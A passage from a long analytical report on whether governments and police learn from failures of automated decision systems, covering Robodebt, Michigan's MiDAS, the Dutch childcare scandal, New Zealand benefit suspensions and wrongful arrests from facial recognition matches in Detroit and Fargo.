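If officials behave like surgeons, those who approved an AI system are the wrong people to review its errors. A deployer could give the job to staff from another department, who would have less reason to explain the errors away.

### Recall orders and fading lessons

A company that regulators force to correct a fault may not learn from it. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, examined all recalls by carmakers selling passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced later ordered recalls more than earlier ordered recalls did. The researchers attributed this partly to shallower learning from compulsory recalls.

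A simpler explanation is that when a carmaker recalls faulty cars voluntarily, the regulator has fewer left to order back, whether or not the carmaker's factories have improved. Recall counts also depend on what companies are willing to admit. Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls but not ordered ones. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* (2017) describes earlier findings on whether companies learn from recalls as mixed. The car study is therefore a weak argument for leaving AI deployers to correct themselves.

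Companies may forget even the lessons they take seriously. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of them had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a boxed warning to its label. Afterwards these companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. As time passed, they became less cautious and returned to other priorities, which led to further errors.

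These measures track what companies worked on, and only indirectly how safe their drugs were. If regulators demanded extra trials after an error, some of the rise and fall would come from those trials starting and finishing. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* (Liu and Triantis, 2024) reproduces the cycle in a simulation, but the simulation assumes that attention to safety erodes, so it is not independent evidence of that erosion.

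### From airlines to AI deployers

*How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2020) describes a review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues that identifies opportunity, motivation and ability as the routes to learning from failure. Airlines have plenty of opportunity and motivation, far more than HMRC's child benefit scheme had.

| Condition | US airline | HMRC's child benefit scheme |
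|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | A crash is almost impossible to hide | An eligible parent who gives up looks like a correct decision |
| Cost to the operator | A crash destroys aircraft and drives away customers | Families lose the money, and HMRC may record a saving |
| Independent investigation | A federal board investigates accidents as routine | Auditors investigated after the rollout had gone wrong |
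| Shared records | Any airline can read the board's findings | HMRC briefed two other public bodies |

None of the studies tested these conditions directly. Researchers need good records, so they mostly study industries where failures are already visible. The transplant data also suggest that visibility is not enough. A death within a day of surgery is obvious and a national database records it, yet the next patients were no safer.

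Visibility is still the condition that benefits agencies and employers could improve most easily. HMRC's pilot alone produced more mistaken suspensions than the 310 airlines had accidents and incidents in fifteen years, but complaints and appeals are a noisy guide to these errors. Research on failure in general has yet to settle how to make such signals less noisy, according to *Conclusions* (2025), the last chapter of an Oxford University Press book on the subject, though random checks would avoid much of the noise.

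How much a failure hurts the agency is harder to change than how visible it is, because a wrong benefits decision mainly hurts someone outside the agency. Some AI deployers, such as driverless car companies, are closer to airlines because one public crash can end their business. Hospitals fall in between, since a bad prediction harms their own patient but the patient's illness may hide the cause. If organizations learn more from failures that are visible and hurt them, driverless car companies should reduce repeated failures faster than hospitals, and hospitals faster than benefits agencies.

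Outside investigators matter partly because they can keep looking after finding the first convenient cause. HMRC's errors had several causes, including a longer matching window, a missing payroll check and a shortage of experienced staff. The airline results suggest that organizations are especially likely to repeat failures with this many causes. An agency that records all of these causes as "data error" is unlikely to see how they combined.

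Shared records work only if other organizations act on them. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but investigators of the 2000 Air France crash found that Air France had not made them. An aviation-style reporting system for AI could have the same problem. AI deployers have one advantage over airlines, because a developer can sometimes correct a shared system for every customer at once. But the developer can also spread a new fault that way, much as the Home Office lengthened its matching window before HMRC noticed.

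To repeat the airline study for AI, researchers would need several years of data from dozens of deployers and a common measure of error. American states that run similar benefits systems could provide both if each state rechecked a random sample of all its decisions every year, including those nobody had appealed.

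## Public inquiries and court records on automated benefits decisions

Judges, auditors, ombudsmen and commissions of inquiry can demand documents that a benefits agency would not publish voluntarily. Some of the fullest records they have produced concern Michigan's unemployment fraud system, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. All three were notorious by early 2021, so we can ask whether the same agencies, or others like them, later made the same mistakes.

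### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported with the earnings their employers reported. In a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that the system spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across every week of the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings afterwards would then appear to have lied.

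MiDAS sent an online questionnaire to people it had flagged for possible fraud, and treated those who did not answer within ten days as having committed it. Many had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000.

Claimants and their lawyers sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings later that year. When it reviewed its old cases, it found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 findings over two years were false. Full automation made the results worse, unless the employees got easier cases. But the 44% error rate with employees involved suggests that the rules and questionnaires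 were also at fault.

The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 Michigan agreed to a further $20 million settlement. The state never held an inquiry as large as Australia's, so outsiders know much less about which officials saw the warnings and decided to continue.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered whole years. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had declared.

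Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, honestly declaring no earnings. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | Half-year in work | Half-year on benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
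| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt comes to A$5,850, though this person owes nothing. Averaging would produce the same bill for someone who drew the benefit during the working half of the year and hid the job, although that person would owe A$6,500. The method therefore could not be used to distinguish honest claimants from dishonest ones.

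Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady, but people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before Robodebt, but automation repeated the error on a much larger scale. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches found each year, whereas the new system could send out 20,000 notices a week. It also left claimants to find the payslips that would clear them. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the department pursued overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Many people no longer had records that old.

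### Five years of warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the department designing the scheme. Pilots of the scheme began in 2015, and the automated version began in July 2016.

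Concealment played a part, as did poor communication. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission referred to it. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek acknowledged the finding for the government in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, the independent MP Chaney (2026) names the two as Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services who misled Social Services officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services who misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

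The Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the scheme at the time. It recommended clearer letters and a full evaluation before any expansion, which left averaging in place. That year, a Senate committee called for the scheme to stop until it was fair. Tribunal members also ruled against individual debts. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so lawyers for later claimants might not hear of them.

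The government stopped using income averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt was unlawful. By then Robodebt had cost A$606 million to run and recovered A$785 million, far less than the A$1.5 billion ministers had expected.

In May 2020 the Australian government promised to repay 470,000 debts raised under robodebt. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement worth about A$1.87 billion, most of it repayments and cancelled debts. A second settlement gives about 125,000 people a share of A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. They should have the money before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

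Counts of Robodebt's victims differ. ACOSS's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025), a statement by Australia's main welfare lobby, gives more than 400,000, while the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000.

### The Dutch childcare scandal

In the Netherlands, most of the harm came from a legal rule. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and expected them to pay the rest. For much of the 2010s, it held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove €500 of their own payments could therefore have to repay the full €10,000.

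From 2013 the authority also used a risk model to choose which applications to check more closely, and the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff then examined the files and demanded repayment. Because the legal rule determined how much families lost, a fairer model would have changed which families suffered but probably would not have reduced the harm much.

Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticized how the same group had been treated. But the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so officials who ignored these warnings could say the judges agreed with them.

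Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the case, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned the next month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

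### What Australia did with its inquiry

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed 57 recommendations. The last, which is unnumbered, is to repeal the exemption for cabinet documents in the freedom of information law. The government accepted the other 56, some only in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

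Just under a year later, it had fully implemented 28 of them, or half, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. At about the same time, the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* reported that Services Australia alone had implemented 25 of the 26 it was leading. An independent body had yet to give final assurance on 11 of those 25, so the two totals probably use different standards.

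Progress on the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations was slowest on those that mattered most for automation. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) marks better consultation with frontline staff as implemented, but lists the consistent legal framework for automated decisions and the body that would audit them as ongoing. In July 2025 ACOSS complained that the government had still not carried out all the commission's recommendations. Chaney introduced a bill with safeguards for automated decisions in September 2026, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists it as before parliament. The government also has its own plans, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

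While the commission was sitting, another automated system was unlawfully cancelling payments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalizes job seekers who miss appointments or other required activities. A 2022 change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel someone's payments, but the computer system never included a step for using it, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

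As a result, 964 people lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP News' *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* identifies another 45 automated cancellations under a different section of the law. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits* puts the total at 1,009. Automation was the direct cause because the software left out the judgment that the new law required, and managers were responsible for leaving it that way.

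The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, had draft legal advice about the problem in March 2024 but let the cancellations continue for about four more months. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the Ombudsman concluded DEWR had apparently passed on to job seekers a risk it could have borne itself.

Draft advice had been a problem in Robodebt too. In 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had it finalized. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that Social Services and Services Australia record their reasons whenever they leave legal advice in draft, and that they settle the question within three months. These recommendations named only those two bodies, so they did not cover DEWR, which received the next draft.

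This repeat doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. Services Australia took part in both failures, but the framework did not replace Robodebt, and a different department controlled the software. The later failure was also far smaller, and DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman about the potentially unlawful cancellations in November 2024. Australian officials may therefore have learned to stop sooner, though they still applied a superseded law for 27 months.

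Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) resumed two parts of the Targeted Compliance Framework on 26 October 2026, including payment cancellations for people who fail to reconnect with their provider within four weeks. According to DEWR, the remaining paused powers should return in early 2027. DEWR says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that their return depends on safeguards, including more human decision-making. Advocates object that the government has not shown that it has fixed the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

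### Dutch students and British parents

The childcare scandal did not lead other Dutch agencies to promptly check their own risk scores. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk score to choose students for home visits. Students scored higher if they were young, attended vocational college or lived close to their parents.

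The score did not include ethnicity, but students with a migration background more often met its criteria, so inspectors visited them disproportionately often. DUO kept using the score for about two and a half years after the parliamentary report on childcare benefits, until journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023. The education minister apologized in March 2024, and that November the government set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

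From at least 2021, this was a case of one deployer repeating a harm that another had already caused. Automation played a modest part. Officials had chosen the criteria without good evidence that these indicated fraud, and a clerk with a printed checklist could have discriminated in the same way. But a score makes a hunch look more objective and applies it to every student.

HMRC's child benefit scheme resembles Robodebt. Robodebt used an annual average instead of fortnightly earnings, and HMRC used booked journeys instead of residence. Both schemes left the people affected to correct the resulting errors. HMRC could have learned of this problem from its own pilot and from Australia's Royal Commission, which had reported two years before the 2025 rollout. Automated matching allowed HMRC to suspend thousands of payments, but staff approved each suspension and HMRC had dropped its payroll check.

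### New Zealand's rushed law

New Zealand's wrongful benefit suspensions of 2026 began with a new requirement to review about 330,000 people's benefits every year. The Ministry of Social Development asked them to confirm their circumstances and suspended payments if they did not reply in time. According to the ministry's *Automated decision making fact sheet* (2025), simple automated rules would trigger some reviews, request information and stop some benefits. In its documents, the ministry estimated that the whole automation package would save NZ$158 million.

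Parliament passed the law in just over five weeks. The law left out a clause that would have protected a winter heating supplement for pensioners and veterans, and 16,270 of them had the supplement wrongly suspended, as the Ministry of Social Development acknowledges in *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). It is hard to blame automation for these suspensions, since a careful clerk following the same law would have suspended the same payments.

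A paperwork backlog caused the other suspensions. The ministry had expected a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, and each change took staff time. The ministry counted 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary help who lost payments because staff hadn't processed their returned forms before the deadline, together roughly one for every ten reviews it had carried out by September. Automation made the staff shortage more harmful because payments stopped at the deadline even when returned forms were still waiting. A rule against stopping payments while a returned form is unread would have prevented these suspensions despite the backlog.

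A staff member asked about the heating payments on 30 April, two days after they began. The opposition Labour Party's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* also gives the 30 April date. Senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem on 13 August, according to NEWS WIRE's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes the ministry's review. Between those dates, frontline staff and MPs' offices kept asking, and the ministry kept replying that the system was working as the law required. The reply was correct, but nobody then asked whether the law did what Parliament had intended.

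On 29 May, a month after the first query, Parliament passed a second law allowing broader use of automated decisions, as the governing National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) announced. In August the prime minister and the social development minister both told Parliament that no main benefits had been wrongly cut, but the ministry then confirmed that some had, according to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026). The ministers had no count to rely on, and to produce one the ministry had to go through 51,000 files individually.

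The mechanism was quite different from Robodebt's, so it is hard to call this the same harm, but the warning was handled similarly. New Zealand's ministry did publish its findings within a month of the matter reaching senior leaders, and it repaid what it owed, though NEWS WIRE notes that the law does not allow it to pay compensation as well.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for bias before putting it into regular use. The model scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for further investigation. Although the city had left out nationality and other sensitive characteristics, an early version tested on past cases still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which appeared to correct the difference.

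The city then ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined the project and found that the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also was no better than caseworkers at selecting applications, and the city dropped it that November.

The results of HMRC's pilot were at least as alarming as Amsterdam's, but HMRC mainly measured money saved, while Amsterdam measured wrongful flags for different groups of applicants. Smart Check was also easier for Amsterdam to drop because it found no more errors than the existing process. A biased model that saved millions would have been harder to give up. Dropping Smart Check also returned the choice of whom to flag to caseworkers, who may have biases of their own.

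### Who knew, and how often agencies avoid failure

Inquiries are unusually good at establishing who knew what, and when. They found that one Australian department had advice against averaging while another was designing it, and that an official had misled the Ombudsman. No performance statistic could have revealed either fact. Such findings help show whether organizations were unable or unwilling to act. Human Services officials who never saw the advice of November 2014 may have been unable to act on it, whereas DEWR had its advice in 2024 and chose to wait.

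But governments hold inquiries after disasters, so inquiries show very little about how often similar agencies avoid disasters. Suppose staff raise serious concerns about data-matching schemes at 80 agencies. If 75 agencies fix the problem and five do not, inquiries into those five will find ignored warnings every time, even though 94% of warnings worked. The true share could also be very low. Nobody can work it out from the scandals alone, and Amsterdam is only one counterexample. The Royal Commission's proposed auditing body could help if it also examined schemes that nobody had complained about.

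Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Commissioners know which memo turned out to be right, but the official who received it may have had dozens of others about problems that never occurred. This is a weaker excuse for decisions in Robodebt's later years than for those in 2014, because complaints had been public since 2016.

Official bodies can even disagree about what one person did. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when ministers approved the scheme, had allowed cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption commission found that he had not acted corruptly and had relied on his department's advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) maintains that the anti-corruption commission also cleared him of misleading cabinet. The two bodies applied different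 tests, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

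## Case records and usage data on police facial recognition

The inquiries into benefits scandals could not show how often agencies avoid a scandal, because nobody had counted the warnings that prevented one. Police facial recognition is better documented in one respect, because lawsuits describe individual wrongful arrests in detail and Detroit, the city with the most named cases, also publishes how many searches its police run.

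### From a photo to a suspect

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, usually a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with those in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence photos, and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones. An examiner either picks a face from the list and passes the name to investigators as a lead, or decides that none is close enough.

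The software searches for similar faces even when the culprit's face is not in the database. Detroit's lead reports now carry a warning that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but also an innocent person who looks very much like them.

Police often put the chosen person's photo in a line-up with several others and ask a witness to pick the culprit. A pick is weaker confirmation of the match than it seems, because the software selected this person for looking like the culprit, and the witness is also judging by looks. Suppose half of a force's leads are right, and witnesses pick the culprit 70% of the time when the culprit is in the line-up. If they would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, picking the suspect raises the chance that police have the right person from 50%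 to 88%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 54%.

The line-up in Robert Williams's case was even weaker evidence. After a thief stole watches from a Detroit store in 2018, police sent a blurry still from the security footage to the state police, whose search returned an old licence photo of Williams. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, police then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the same footage. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours. The detective had left the weaknesses of both the match and the line-up out of the warrant application.

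### Fifteen known arrests

In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, counted 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is not on their list, brings the known total to 15. In November, a judge allowed his suit against a Kentucky detective to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

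| Arrest | Person | Police behind the case | Known details |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results |
| July 2019 | Michael Oliver | Detroit | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
| January 2020 | Robert Williams | Detroit | The line-up witness had not seen the crime |
| June 2021 | Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | She lived in Oklahoma |
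| August 2021 | Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | He spent 16 months in custody |
| March 2022 | Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | – |
| November 2022 | Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | He lived far from the crime |
| February 2023 | Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| September 2023 | Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | A private security system produced the match |
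| August 2024 | Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | He told police he had been 300 miles away |
| 2024 | Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | He was not at the bank when the fraud took place |
| October 2024 | Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | – |
| April 2025 | Trevis Williams | New York City | He was eight inches taller than the suspect |
| July 2025 | Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | She lived in Tennessee |
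| August 2025 | Beau Burgess | Orlando | – |

The dates are the ACLU's where it gives them, though CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) puts Dillon's arrest in 2023.

Police made much the same mistakes in many of these cases. In January 2025 The Washington Post published an investigation of the eight cases it knew of. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police had not checked the suspect's alibi in six of them, had failed to collect key evidence in five, had ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and had ignored contradictory evidence in two. Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police arrested after a line-up built around a match. In other cases an officer only compared the two photos, which has the same flaw as the line-up.

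According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary, *Arrested by AI*, the Post found that at least 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly in violation of the departments' own policies. Osorio's complaint cites a Florence policy that allowed police to use matches only as leads.

The ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known cases police had received a warning that a match is not an identification. But such warnings usually don't explain what would count as further evidence, so some officers who added a line-up may have believed they were complying because the arrest no longer rested on the match alone.

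In April 2021, the ACLU sued Detroit over Robert Williams's arrest. The table lists 12 arrests after that date. By then, any force that used the technology could have learned of the danger with a little effort, so these 12 count as repeats. One was in Detroit, and the other 11 were cross-deployer repeats, each by a different force.

A single match can also look like several pieces of evidence as it passes between organizations. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told the first county's police that facial recognition had identified her, but described her to the next two counties only as a suspect in the first county's case. All three counties sought her arrest, and she spent six months in jail, although social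 media posts tagged to Oklahoma would have supported her alibi.

The count of fifteen wrongful arrests is a minimum. Police tend to treat a match as a lead that they need not present in court, so many defendants never learn of it. Kimberlee Williams's case became widely known only in 2026, almost five years after her arrest. In New York, the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). One of the seven, Trevis Williams's, is already in the count, and the other six would bring the total to 21. The watchdog report, published in November 2026, found gaps in the New York police's training, oversight and record keeping.

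The table lists one to three arrests in each year from 2019 to 2025. Without the number of searches nationwide, it cannot show whether police have become more careful while searching more or have not improved at all.

### The Angela Lipps case

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Police in West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud and ran the photo from a fake card through their own facial recognition software, which returned the name of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's detectives found too little evidence to charge anyone, but they gave her name to the neighbouring Fargo police at Fargo's request, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

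Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed the search had also used the surveillance photos. A fraudster can put anyone's picture on a fake card, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured on it. An officer looked at Lipps's social media and decided she resembled the suspect. According to FindLaw, the county prosecutor's office then applied for a warrant and a judge approved it. Her lawyers say in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) that they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had been in North Dakota.

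US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting four children. She spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and about 55 more in North Dakota. The total is a little over five months, which news reports often round up to six.

The match may not explain all of that time. Fargo police say the July arrest was for a probation violation, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that officials could not separate time served for the violation from delays over extradition. Lipps first appeared in court in North Dakota on 31 October, but nobody told the detective until 5 December that she was in the local jail. He needed her lawyer's permission to interview her and got it on 19 December. Prosecutors dropped the charges four days later.

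Bank records showed that she was more than 1,200 miles away during the thefts. The jail released her on Christmas Eve with four cents and no winter coat. She could not pay her bills from jail, and lost her home, her car and her dog, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

Fargo police took almost three more months to find their central error, which was that nobody had searched with the surveillance photos. In March 2026 the police chief, Dave Zibolski, was still defending the investigation, as the headline of WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* shows. After he discovered the error, he acknowledged mistakes on 24 March and apologized to the public, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He attributed the errors to a lack of knowledge or an oversight.

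The Fargo Police Department had no policy on facial recognition at the time of the arrest because it did not operate the software itself, so it may have assumed that Detroit's problems had little to do with its own work. The department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy issued the day after the apology, requires a supervisor to approve each search and to check for independent evidence before a case goes to prosecutors. Officers may no longer ask other police departments to run searches for them, and a commander must review searches and case outcomes every month.

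These rules would probably have stopped the case against Lipps. However, the policy does not mention line-ups, and it lists reviewing social media accounts as one way to substantiate an identity. Such a review is useful if the officer looks for evidence of where the suspect was, but an officer who only looks for a resemblance, as seems to have happened with Lipps, could still believe that they had corroborated the match.

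Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges, among other things, that the detective did not disclose that the match came from the card. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Detroit before and after the settlement

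Detroit bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for almost two years without a policy. Its 2019 policy allowed searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, and barred arrests based solely on a match, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, and held her in a cell for 11 hours. The city had by then been fighting Williams's lawsuit for nearly two years, so her arrest is a clear case of the same deployer repeating a harm.

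Woodruff sued, and the Detroit police tightened their procedures that year. Two captains had to review any warrant request in a case involving facial recognition. Officers from outside the investigation had to run the line-up, showing photos one at a time without knowing which was the suspect's. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* compares using the matched photo in a line-up to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup".

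In June 2024 the city settled with Williams. It paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and accepted a structural remedy, meaning terms that change how the deployer works. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) closes the gap left by a warning alone. It bars officers from requesting a warrant based only on a match and a line-up, and from holding a line-up at all unless other reliable evidence points to the suspect.

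Several other terms deal with specific failures in the earlier cases. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on every lead, and two commanders must give written approval for any resulting arrest. Officers must complete training before they can request a search. Any warrant request they make must come with a report that includes the original photo and describes its flaws, so the judge should see information that the judge in Williams's case did not. Officers who break the policy can lose their jobs. For four years, the city may not weaken these protections and the court can enforce them.

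The settlement also required the department to review every arrest or warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had 180 days to check each one for independent evidence, and the department had to notify prosecutors of any case without it. In 2026 a spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the review was complete but did not immediately provide its findings, and the department does not appear to have published them. This is a serious gap because the review covered people who never sued. Its findings could at least show how many arrests lacked independent evidence, though some of the people arrested may have been guilty.

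Detroit police used facial recognition far less after 2023. They ran 115 searches in 2020, 136 in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. They ran 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The ACLU's list contains no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's.

This clean record covers too few searches to show that each search has become safer. Published totals exist for three years before 2024 and add up to 351 searches. Dividing all three known wrongful arrests by 351 gives 0.85%, which overstates the known rate because the total leaves out searches in other years. Even at that rate, nine searches would lead to an average of 0.08 wrongful arrests, with a 93% chance of none. At nine searches a year, Detroit would need almost 40 years without a wrongful arrest before luck became an unlikely explanation.

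Using facial recognition less often still helps. If the risk per search stayed the same, cutting searches from 100 a year to nine would prevent about nine in ten of the expected wrongful arrests.

The department credits the drop to its new August 2024 policies, but the timing suggests they were not the only cause. If officers had kept searching at the 2023 pace, they would have made about 58 searches by the end of July. They made only 28 in all of 2024, so use must have dropped well before August. The 2023 changes, Woodruff's lawsuit and the approaching settlement are plausible reasons.

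Searches also lead to suspects less often than in 2020, when 60% produced a possible match. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists one lead from nine searches in 2025, and no recorded breaches of policy. If the chance of a lead were still 60%, a result this low would occur about one time in 260. Examiners may have become stricter, which would be a good sign, but they may also have received worse photos or searched a smaller database. Even if they are stricter, nobody knows whether the remaining leads are more reliable.

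Officers could also have moved their searches elsewhere. The Michigan State Police will run searches for local forces, although Detroit says it includes these in its reports. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, but narrowed its request after they quoted a $1,000 fee.

### The police case for searching

Detroit police defend facial recognition as a source of leads in serious cases. The nine searches in 2025 concerned three murders, three aggravated assaults and three robberies. The Michigan State Police argue that without facial recognition, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slower and more expensive and put the public at greater risk.

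Detroit's police department cannot show how many crimes facial recognition solved, or how many went unsolved when it cut back its use. It spent almost $2.4 million on the technology up to 2022, but told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction. Its searches produced about 69 possible matches in 2020. If even ten of those helped to solve a shooting or a robbery, many residents might accept a small risk of wrongful arrest, particularly if police checked alibis.

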